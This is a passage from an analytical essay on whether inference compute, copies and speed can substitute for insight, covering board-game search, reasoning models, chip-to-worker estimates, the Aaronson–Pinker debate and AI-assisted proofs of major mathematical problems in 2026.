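Even so, searching a few half-moves deeper can make a program much stronger. In the chess records that Thompson and colleagues collected, systems with ten times the compute had ratings 242 points higher. At that rate, a thousandfold increase adds 726 points, and the faster program should score about 98 percent in a match against the slower one. This probably overstates the effect of hardware, since chess software was improving during the same decades.

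Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. That was enough to search almost seven half-moves deep without pruning, or almost fourteen with ideal pruning. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, examined only about 60,000 positions a second. Yet AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a program much stronger than Deep Blue that examined about 60 million positions a second. AlphaZero's neural network estimated who was winning and which moves were worth examining, so the search could concentrate on a few promising branches.

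AlphaZero probably did more arithmetic per second than Deep Blue, although it looked at far fewer positions, because running its network on a single position took billions of operations. Training the network beforehand had also taken a great deal of computing power. About 5,000 specialized chips ran for nine hours to produce 44 million practice games. AlphaZero used four such chips in the match, and four chips would have needed more than 15 months to play those practice games.

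### Exchanging training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search a better-trained network can replace in Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, saved 2,800 versions of them at various stages and had the versions play each other. On a nine-by-nine board, a network trained with ten times as much compute needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. This trade-off held until the search was down to a single position.

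The result surprised Jones, who had thought of compute during play as much "cheaper" than compute during training. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position that might come up.

The better choice depends on how often someone will use the system. Suppose training costs T and the search for one game costs S. Over n games, the original system costs T + nS, and one with ten times the training and a fifteenth of the search costs 10T + nS/15. The two are equal when

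n = 9T / (14S/15) ≈ 9.6 × T/S.

If the original training takes as much computation as the search for a million games, the extra training reduces total computation only after about 9.6 million games. A mathematician who wants a single proof may therefore do better to run an existing model for longer.

When Jones gave a trained network larger and larger searches, its playing strength rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

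The evidence also comes from a narrow range of problems. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes a similar relation between training compute and playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago. These are also board games with exact rules, in which a program can generate every continuation and determine who has won. Benzon remarked in 2022 that we know how to construct the space of chess positions but have no idea how to construct a space of ideas, let alone search it effectively.

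### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models partly get around this problem, because they write possible next steps themselves and don't need a rule that lists them all.

A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token. If it has to answer at once, a hard multiplication gets no more calculation than an easy one. Writing out intermediate steps lets the model do more calculation before it answers. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68, and then add the two. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use the results it has already written down.

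Older models could also do this when a user asked. Reasoning models have practised it through reinforcement learning, and so picked up habits such as splitting a problem into cases, checking a result in a different way or dropping an approach that isn't working. Developers don't need to write rules for these habits.

The extra text takes a lot of computation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. At 300 billion, a 20-token reply takes 6 trillion FLOP, and the same reply after 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes a thousand times as much. The actual difference is somewhat larger, because the computation per token increases as the text gets longer.

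Longer reasoning also creates more chances for error. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being correct and one mistake ruins the result, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37 percent of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps almost never does. If the model notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, it completes 100 steps correctly 90 percent of the time and 1,000 steps 37 percent of the time. Inference compute helps a model much more if it can find its own errors, which it learns to do mostly in training. This may be why newer models gained more from additional inference compute than older ones in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

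Data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, show where the gains level off. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. Most of the tasks involve software. If each task has a spending limit and unfinished runs count as failures, GPT-5's horizon is about 30 seconds with a very low limit and roughly two hours with a limit of $10. With higher limits it rises to almost three and a half hours, after which more spending doesn't help with the tasks GPT-5 still fails.

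METR's data suggest that models' time horizons have not grown just because companies spend more on each task. When a model succeeds at a task close to its time horizon, the computing costs roughly 3 percent of what a person's work would, and this share has not risen from one leading model to the next. Even with spending limited to 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every three months since 2024.

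The philosopher Toby Ord drew a different conclusion from METR's results, finding moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best models was rising exponentially. He calculated this cost by dividing the spending limit a model needs to reach a given time horizon by the length of that horizon. But the limit also has to be high enough for much longer tasks, because some of the successes that raise the horizon are on those tasks. GPT-5 needs a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, while its successful runs on tasks of that length typically cost $1.29. The lower figure is closer to what a customer would pay for such a task, although it leaves out failed runs, and models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length.

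The rapid progress on METR's tasks seems to come mainly from better models, and higher spending on inference could add to it. The same spending on reasoning achieves more with a better model.

### Repeated attempts

A model can also start again from the beginning. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

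1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 1,000 attempts | 1 million attempts | 1 billion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a thousand attempts are more likely than not to succeed at least once. When the chance is one in a billion, a thousand attempts raise it only to about one in a million. A better model could help far more, because training that raised the chance per attempt to one in a thousand would be worth about as much as making a million times as many attempts.

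The formula also helps explain why scores often rise by a similar amount each time compute increases tenfold. Imagine nine problems that a model solves on any one attempt with probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, and so on down to 1 in a billion. With 100 attempts at each, it solves between one and two of them on average. With 1,000 attempts it solves about one more, and with 10,000 about one more again. The gains stop once the model has practically no chance of solving any of the remaining problems.

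ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles based on Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on it with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5 percent with 1,024. The second run used about 170 times as much compute and got about half as many puzzles wrong.

Jones noticed that even Hex is a little like a game in which more attempts give a better chance of winning. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. The same thing happens in a much simpler game, in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two times out of three. Jones suggests that programs with more compute may just have a larger pool of strategies to choose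 from. Jones also looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might have indicated that a network had discovered some key insight, and found none. But the match with the simpler game could be a coincidence, and other games might behave differently.

In the formula, one success is enough, but in practice somebody also has to find it among the failures. Suppose one of a model's thousand attempts at a problem is correct. A checker that accepts every correct answer and one percent of the wrong ones will let through the correct answer and about ten wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only a 9 percent chance of being right. More attempts don't improve this figure, because right and wrong answers increase in the same proportion. To make an accepted answer 99 percent reliable, the checker could let through only about one wrong answer in 100,000. Harder problems require a more accurate checker, because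 correct attempts are rarer. If the chance of success per attempt were one in a billion, the checker could let through only about one wrong answer in 100 billion.

Lean comes close to this standard for mathematical proofs. Software tests are useful but less strict, because a program can pass all of them and still contain a mistake.

Without a checker, a developer can run many attempts and choose the most common answer. If 40 percent of attempts give the correct answer and no wrong answer gets more than 10 percent, the correct one will nearly always be the most common among a hundred attempts, and running a million would add almost nothing. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, more attempts make it more certain to be chosen. This method is also useless for finding a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts.

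Repeated attempts may also fail in the same way. Suppose a model always solves one problem in a thousand and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is one in a thousand, but repeating an attempt wastes computing power. The formula applies only if p is the chance of success on the particular problem and the attempts are independent.

### How many workers a chip can replace

In another comment in 2022, Aaronson asked what would happen when we could launch "a billion processes in datacenters", each with the insight of the mathematician Terence Tao or the physicist Edward Witten. Whether a process could have that insight is a separate question, but we can estimate how many chips a billion processes would need.

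A company that has just trained a model already has the hardware to run many copies of it. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 in parallel, each producing ten words a second. A simple calculation gives a similar number. Each token takes about three times as much computation in training as in use, so chips that processed 10 trillion training tokens in 100 days could produce about 3.5 million tokens a second with the finished model. Ten words are about 13 tokens, so that is enough for about 270,000 copies. The model's size doesn't affect this result, because a model twice as large would have needed twice as many chips to finish training in 100 days. In practice the number would be lower, because chips usually do less useful arithmetic per second when generating text than when training.

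But ten words a second may be more or less than a person's work, depending on how good the words are. It is more informative to compare the computation with the human time it replaces. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, gives a typical figure of about 3 × 10^12 FLOP per second of human time, for tasks an AI system can do. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second in theory. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 5 to 30 percent of their maximum when they run models. At 15 percent, the chip delivers 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and does the work of

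(3 × 10^14) / (3 × 10^12) = 100 people.

The chip doesn't sleep either, so in 24 hours it could do as much as 300 people who each work eight hours.

Other ways of estimating the figure give very different results. Epoch AI puts human thinking speed at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If one GPT-5 token is worth one token of human thought, matching a second of human time takes between 8 × 10^11 and 5 × 10^12 FLOP. But in METR's tests, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour of human work, which gives between 3 × 10^12 and 2 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

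*Compute as People* uses prices to estimate that one H100 chip does the work of two people. In METR's data, about $80 of model use replaced 13 hours of human labour. That is roughly $6 per hour of labour replaced, about half the hourly cost of renting an H100. This method treats the price customers pay as the cost of the computation, although that price may include a large profit.

The oldest approach is to estimate how much calculation a brain does, which is often put at about 10^15 FLOP per second. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* uses that figure to compare all the world's people with all its AI systems, and rejects the cruder comparison between a chip's clock speed and the firing rate of neurons. But a model doesn't have to imitate a brain to do someone's job.

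| Basis of the estimate | FLOP per second of human time | People per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's typical figure | 3 × 10^12 | 100 |
| GPT-5 at human thinking speed | 8 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^12 | 60 to 360 |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks | 3 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^14 | 2 to 110 |
| Prices, in *Compute as People* | about 1.5 × 10^14 | 2 |
| Calculation in the brain | 10^15 | 0.3 |

Aaronson's billion processes would need 10 million chips at 100 people per chip, or 500 million at two per chip. *Compute as People* puts Nvidia's installed computing power at the end of 2024 at the equivalent of about 4 million H100s. That much computing power could do the work of 400 million people by Binder's conversion, but 8 million by the paper's own, which is less than one percent of the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers.

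Epoch AI combined the thinking-speed and METR methods to estimate that OpenAI's inference chips alone are equivalent to 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Applying Binder's figure to the same hardware gives almost 120 million, if a worker does eight hours a day. That is well inside the interval, so the estimates don't really contradict each other, but none of them is precise enough for a forecast that requires the number to within a factor of ten.

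FLOP is also an imperfect measure for this purpose. To produce a token, a chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory, and with long texts it often spends more time fetching data than doing arithmetic. Better memory can therefore allow more copies to run even if arithmetic capacity stays the same. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

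For the same reason, Li and Bye (2026) based their forecast in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* on expected shipments of fast memory. They estimate that hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. They add that delays in building data centers could leave some of this hardware temporarily idle.

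These numbers apply only to tasks the models can do. Epoch AI points out that people can do many tasks that current models can't, however much inference compute the models use, so adding chips doesn't replace any workers on those tasks. When the models can do a task, they are often much cheaper than people. Epoch AI puts the cost of an hour of debugging at $50 to $100 for a software engineer and $1 to $10 for GPT-5.

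### Work that copies cannot divide

Some work takes a certain amount of time however many workers there are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds, before the factory produced robots much faster.

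Suppose a project takes one worker 100 days, and 20 of those days are spent on steps that must happen one after another. Ten workers can finish it in 28 days, because they divide the other 80 among themselves. A thousand workers need slightly more than 20 days, and so do a million. Increasing the workforce from ten to a million therefore saves only about eight days.

If the sequential steps consist of thinking, faster copies can shorten them. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 percent of its computing power. Together, these copies would produce as many words as 50 million copies at human speed, but each could finish a year's worth of consecutive reasoning in about a week. The forecast depends on large gains in efficiency before then. Faster copies wouldn't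 shorten the wait for concrete to set or for a patient to recover.

A million copies of an AI system working on the same project have to choose different tasks, learn from each other's results and combine them. Two teams that make the same discovery produce little more than one, since a discovery only needs to be made once. Trammell calls the tools for this coordination "parallelization technology" and mentions Anthropic's agent teams as an example. He argues that at any given time these tools limit how many researchers a project can use, and that raising the limit is itself a research problem.

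A new copy of an AI system can start with everything another copy knows, and copies can share code and records of experiments without years of education. But because they start out the same, copies tend to overlook the same things. They are currently much less varied than a human team, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He thinks that future training could make copies more varied than a human team.

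## Speed against insight: the sped-up Einstein and the mathematics of 2026

Aaronson had opened his side of the debate in June 2022 with an example similar to Trammell's hundred Einsteins, a machine Einstein that thinks a thousand times faster than the real one. Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, this machine would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. The real Einstein needed about a year for the first theory and ten more for the second, and a thousandth of ten years is less than four days. In a year, the machine would do a thousand years of thinking in peak mental condition.

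If nothing else worked, the machine could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson didn't expect anyone to build AI this way, but he imagined the simulated Einstein in a comfortable study, proposing experiments to living physicists. An experiment that took a month would feel to the simulated Einstein like 83 years.

He then added equally fast versions of von Neumann, Ramanujan, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, with thousands of copies in contact with one another. He thought this community would quickly become the leading intellectual force on Earth. The original humans would have little to do except understand its results and put them into practice.

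### The objections of 2022

Pinker replied that even genius is patchy, and that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein". He cited quantum physics and Einstein's belief in the early 1950s that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear bombing unless it submitted to such a government. Speeding up Russell's thinking would produce the same proposal in nanoseconds without making it any wiser.

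Pinker also objected on mathematical grounds that the number of possible scientific theories presumably grows exponentially with their complexity. Each extra bit in a theory's length doubles the search, so a thousandfold speed-up only extends the search to theories about ten bits longer. For a theory of 300 bits, Pinker called that "a rounding error". Scientists succeed because they search only the tiny part of the space where true theories are likely to be, and he argued that this takes a better mind, which speed doesn't provide.

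Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". He started with a simulation of Einstein, which already had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the space of theories, and then sped it up. He could have imagined a mind with better shortcuts than Einstein's, but he didn't want to assume anything that might be impossible.

His reply works for the discoveries Einstein actually made. However large the space was, Einstein found general relativity in about ten years, so a mind like his at a thousand times the speed would find it in days. It is less clear what the machine would discover next. If each additional bit of difficulty doubles the time a discovery takes, even with Einstein's shortcuts, then ten thousand years of thought would reach theories ten bits harder than general relativity. Whether there is anything important in that range depends on physics, and neither man could know.

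Davis proposed a different test in the comments. He imagined a mediocre scientist of 1910, one who rejected special relativity, atomic theory, the kinetic theory of heat and Darwinian evolution, sped up a thousandfold. Davis expected thousands of mediocre papers and no great breakthrough. The man might have had as high an IQ as Einstein or Max Planck, so he lacked something other than speed, and perhaps other than IQ. Davis granted that a sped-up Einstein might have written the great papers of 1905 within a day and general relativity within a week, but he saw no reason to be confident about how much more would have followed. He also asked "So what?" about playing a videotape of all human history at a thousand times the speed, since everything would just happen a thousand times as fast.

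Benzon suspected that Davis was right and compared ideas to diamonds. Most diamonds seem to lie in a type of rock called kimberlite, and even there they are rare. A robot that found them a thousand times as fast as human miners, at 10 to 100 times the hourly cost, would cut the cost of each diamond from kimberlite to between a hundredth and a tenth of what it is now. In the middle of Vermont, the same robot would find nothing, however efficiently it dug. Benzon thought Einstein's intellectual style had worked as a kind of map, which led him to about a decade of discoveries and then into a desert. A faster Einstein would have explored the desert much more thoroughly without finding any more.

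The comparison is good, but it assumes that the robots stay where somebody put them. A robot that can test a site in an hour instead of six weeks can try many sites, and a thousand robots can start in a thousand places. Speed and numbers can partly replace a map if the deposits aren't too rare, but nobody in 2022 knew how rare they were.

Aaronson answered such doubts in a later comment by supposing that each of his billion processes had the insight of a Tao or a Witten, as well as speed. He asked whether all important intellectual work wouldn't then obviously move to them, with humans continuing only as a hobby, and said he was still waiting for someone to explain why he was wrong. By then the disagreement was mostly about whether machines could have such insight at all.

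Mathematics is a better place to test this than physics, where progress depends partly on how long experiments take. A proof needs no laboratory, and Lean can check whether it is correct. In 2026, AI systems became good enough at mathematics to make the test possible.

### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, a place where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

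On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that a fluid starting at rest and moved by a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed. In the proof, a vortex spirals inward and stretches thin, speeding up without limit as it shrinks, while its energy stays finite.

The company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, so they set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones and a few other important questions. They told some groups to try to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to try to disprove it. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

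They also tried some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction (viscosity). Nearly 100 agents solved that one in about 50 hours. The researchers then concluded that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They replaced the model with a further trained version when one became available, and passed the most useful insights between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents. It finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

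The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion tokens. At the human thinking speed that Epoch AI assumes, one person would need more than 2,000 years to think that much. But the individual agents weren't especially fast. If 10,000 of them had worked for the whole 88 hours, each would have produced about 41 tokens a second, only five times the human rate. Each would have done about as much thinking as a person does in eleven working weeks. So the effort resembled Aaronson's community of minds much more than his sped-up Einstein.

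Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems. Buckmaster says that progress was slow for most of the year and that the first AI-written proof Alpöge sent him was the most horrendous he had ever read. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the two used Claude and OpenAI's Codex extensively and had their breakthrough on 15 August. A week later, they had a Lean-verified proof that the Euler equations can develop a singularity under a smooth force.

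Their year shows how a person's pace can limit such work. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates that AI makes him about 50 percent more productive at mathematics, although it often does in minutes what would have taken him hours. He still has to think of theorems worth proving, reorganize the arguments and understand them. OpenAI's agents could use an intermediate result without waiting for anyone to understand it. But they also had a much newer model, so we can't tell from the contrast between a year and 88 hours how much the people slowed things down.

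Both teams also relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. While most specialists were using computer simulations to look for singularities, Martínez-Zoroa began developing a method in his 2021 dissertation that needs no computer. It layers infinitely many well-behaved solutions of the equations to make a new solution that contains a singularity. By 2023, he and Córdoba had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, but the outside force became too irregular for the Millennium problem. The remaining step was to keep the force smooth, which both AI-assisted teams managed to do.

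In Benzon's terms, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already found the kimberlite. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. The rumour also helped by suggesting that AI could solve the problem and that it was worth millions of dollars in computing. The agents still found something that the two specialists who knew the method best had not, so their work was more than routine. But the proof is weak evidence that AI could have found the method itself.

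The rumour had been about Buckmaster and Alpöge, and a dispute over credit followed. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on their sessions in Codex, where they had been putting all their drafts. He says it didn't answer that question. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. It recognizes their priority on the Euler equations with an outside force, and points out that its own Euler result has no such force. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the pair's drafts helped train the model, but if they did, part of the insight came from the pair.

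On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result that needs no outside force. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Terence Tao described their written proof as readable but incomplete. The result got little attention because Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day.

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

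Alpöge's account of that proof, quoted at length by Mowshowitz, reveals more about insight than the Navier–Stokes announcement because it records who thought of what. It begins with an easier relative of the Riemann hypothesis, proved decades ago, that concerns equations over finite number systems. Sergei Stepanov later found a particularly simple argument for it, using a polynomial that has a repeated root at every solution of the equation. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repeats, so if every solution is a root repeated m times, the equation has at most d/m solutions. For example, if the degree is 1,000 and every root repeats ten times, there are at most 100 solutions.

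This argument doesn't carry over to ordinary whole numbers, because they have nothing obviously like a repeated root. Alpöge says it would correspond to "something like differentiating whole numbers". He and Claude had two different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided them to the right setting for the full problem. There they tried chaining together theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, so that each link would imitate a repetition of the root. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X links, which is a thousand links when X is a million. Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and wrote that near the end "Claude far outpaced me".

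On this account, Alpöge provided most of Benzon's map, and Claude found the diamonds. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, emphasizes Alpöge's contribution, arguing that current AI could not have done it alone and that an exceptionally talented mathematician had guided the work for months. In August, a member of Anthropic's staff had simply asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but unexpectedly improved a bound on how many zeros of the zeta function satisfy the hypothesis.

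This supports Marcus only weakly, because the models were also improving. Alpöge's timeline of the decisive steps runs only from 6 October, when OpenAI published a related result, to 16 November. We don't know what the November model would have done without him. OpenAI's October release makes it harder to claim that expert guidance is generally necessary. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine article in which Konstantin Kakaes reports that OpenAI's models produced most of those several hundred results from a single prompt.

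It is also hard to tell from the proof how much effort it took. Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic has disclosed how much computing power the proof required. More than 99 percent of its 17 million lines were unnecessary, so its length is weak evidence of an enormous brute-force calculation. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that it proves exactly the same theorems. If a line averages ten tokens, writing all 17 million once would take less than 0.2 percent of the tokens that OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes, but how much the model wrote and threw away is unknown.

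Hardly anyone had expected the proof so soon. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put it in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they still put it around 2035. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Tao had also said in March that people prize such problems partly because a solution should require new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Benzon was right that nobody has a map of the space of ideas, and in this case people had overestimated how far away a proof was.

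A few days later, two laboratories reached the same result almost at once. The determinant and the permanent of a square table of numbers are sums of the same products, except that half of the products in the determinant get a minus sign. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly. A conjecture from the late 1970s is that no reasonably small sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic released a proof of this conjecture on 23 November and OpenAI released one later the same day.

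The two proofs give different lower bounds on the number of operations, which suggests that the second was not just a copy of the first. The same two companies had also reached the 3-SAT result independently in October. Some problems seem to come within reach of any system above a certain level of ability, which would explain both cases more convincingly than luck.

### Thirty-two of the hundred most-studied problems

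Individual successes can mislead, since people hear about the problems AI solves and not about those it doesn't. Binder therefore ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in the titles and abstracts of their papers, and counted those that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved since May 2026. They had resolved 32 of the top 100, more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four.

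| Rank of problem | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Increase in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96-fold |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39-fold |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57-fold |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47-fold |

Historically, mathematicians solved about one percent of these problems a year, whatever their rank. The recent rate is roughly 40 to 100 times as high, which is a large increase but far below a thousandfold. Binder allows that several of the solutions may be flawed, though that wouldn't change the overall result much. More importantly, a new tool first solves the problems that were already within its reach. If the remaining problems are harder for AI, the rate will fall once the easier ones are solved.

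Davis's mediocre scientist, writing thousands of mediocre papers, would have solved many obscure problems and few famous ones, but in Binder's table the solution rate hardly depends on a problem's rank, and it is highest for the top ten. The AI results also don't look like the product of trying examples faster than anyone else, because they are similar in kind to people's. About a fifth of the AI results in the top 300 are explicit counterexamples, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade, and disproofs in general make up a third of both groups.

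Some critics nonetheless see something close to Davis's prediction happening. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems at once. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call this "industrial pollution" in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They argue that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticized, generalized and absorbed it, and that a flood of unreadable proofs uses up the attention this requires. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* and define a proof as something that gives people insight, which the AI proofs so far do not.

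Pinker and Aaronson disagreed about the insight it takes to find a theory, while De Toffoli and Duede want the insight a reader gets from a proof. A system may have plenty of the first kind and still explain very little to readers. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the original Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems, but the guide still rests on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. Aaronson (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026) thinks mathematicians would find all sorts of uses for the new ideas if they understood them. He considers this one more reason to keep human understanding at the center of mathematics, unless people are happy to leave that to AI too.

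### What a solution costs

Binder estimated that, for most problems, the successful solutions took surprisingly little inference compute. If speed and numbers had replaced insight, they should have taken enormous amounts.

| Task | Problems with data | Mean compute (FLOP) | Range (FLOP) | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving | 9 | 2.7 × 10^19 | 1.6 × 10^18 to 8.0 × 10^19 | $110 |
| Writing the proof in Lean | 49 | 2.3 × 10^20 | 2.5 × 10^18 to 2.0 × 10^21 | $940 |
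| Solving Navier–Stokes | 1 | 6.5 × 10^23 | – | $2.7 million |

Binder compares this with the 0.37 years of full-time research that he estimates a mathematician needs for a single paper. He considers that a rough and probably optimistic estimate for solving one of these problems, since Andrew Wiles spent seven years on Fermat's last theorem. If a full-time year has 2,000 hours, $110 replaced about 740 hours of work, at 15 cents an hour.

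We can use the same figures to estimate roughly how widely the models searched. If all the compute for Navier–Stokes went into its 130 billion tokens, each token took 5 × 10^12 FLOP, and the average solution took 5.4 million tokens. A person thinking at Epoch AI's assumed speed would produce that many in about 22 working days. If each token took only 300 billion FLOP, as it might for GPT-5, the average solution would have taken 90 million tokens, or a year and a half of a person's working time. Either way, the models thought about as much as a mathematician might for such a problem, so they can't have examined more than a tiny fraction of the possible arguments.

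This is fairly good evidence against brute effort. By the formula for repeated attempts, a system that made a few hundred attempts must have had a reasonable chance of success on each. Pinker said that progress depends on the quality of a search and not just its speed, and these models seem to have succeeded because their search had become good enough. Their success also bears out Aaronson's view that nothing prevents a machine from having such shortcuts. A thousand sped-up copies of GPT-3 would have been much closer to Davis's scientist of 1910.

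Navier–Stokes is the exception, because by Binder's estimate it took about 24,000 times as much compute as the average of the nine. That is slightly more than was used to train Chinchilla. Large numbers of agents probably did matter there. But OpenAI says the sudden improvement in its model was one reason it tried the problem, and 10,000 copies of the previous model might have found nothing.

Solving a problem takes a model little compute, but most of the compute behind that ability went into training. Training Grok 4 alone used enough for some 18 million solutions at Binder's average. He leaves training out because companies pay for it mainly to sell models for programming and other work, so skill in mathematics is largely a side effect. That is the right choice for someone who already has a model and wants to know how much compute one more theorem would take. An estimate of the compute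 that mathematical insight requires would have to include at least part of the training, as well as the experiments that led to it. The figure of ten years for Einstein's work on general relativity similarly leaves out his education.

The estimates are uncertain. Companies rarely publish the relevant figures, so Binder inferred compute from what they did release, and nine problems are a small sample. A company may also be more willing to publish a cost when it is impressively low. For Navier–Stokes, Binder's $2.7 million agrees reasonably well with an estimate of "several million dollars" by Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, reported by Quanta Magazine. Willison calculated that all 300 billion tokens of OpenAI's September effort would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which puts the 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes at $6.5 million. The estimates for Navier–Stokes differ by a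 factor of two or three, much less than the difference between Navier–Stokes and the other problems.

The failed attempts could change the average more. Suppose a company spends $110 on each of 1,000 problems and solves ten of them. Counting the failures, each success costs $11,000 instead of $110. Even that would be a modest price for a theorem that mathematicians had wanted for decades, but the ratio of attempts to successes is unknown. OpenAI's September effort gives some indication of it. More than half of the tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, including the Riemann hypothesis, and the company reported no solutions among them apart from the Euler equations.

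## AI research: whether better thinking can replace computing power

An AI system can prove a theorem without running experiments, but a researcher who thinks of a better way to train models usually has to train some to find out whether it works, and that takes chips. AI research is therefore a harder test than mathematics of what thinking alone can do. It also matters more whether thinking is enough in AI research, because better methods produce more ability from the same hardware, and that ability can be used to find still better methods. AI systems could become far more capable without any extra chips if thinking can replace experiments; otherwise, the supply of computing power limits their progress however clever they become.

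### How the loop could speed up or slow down

Suppose a company uses an AI system as a researcher and has enough chips to run 10,000 copies of it. The copies find a method that makes models twice as efficient. The same chips can now run 20,000 copies, which look for the next improvement.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, and twice as many copies of the AI do research twice as fast. If every doubling requires the same amount of work, the second takes six months and the third takes three, and the company can complete any number of doublings within two years. If each doubling requires twice as much work as the one before, the extra copies exactly offset the extra work, and every doubling takes a year. If each requires three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so the loop slows down.

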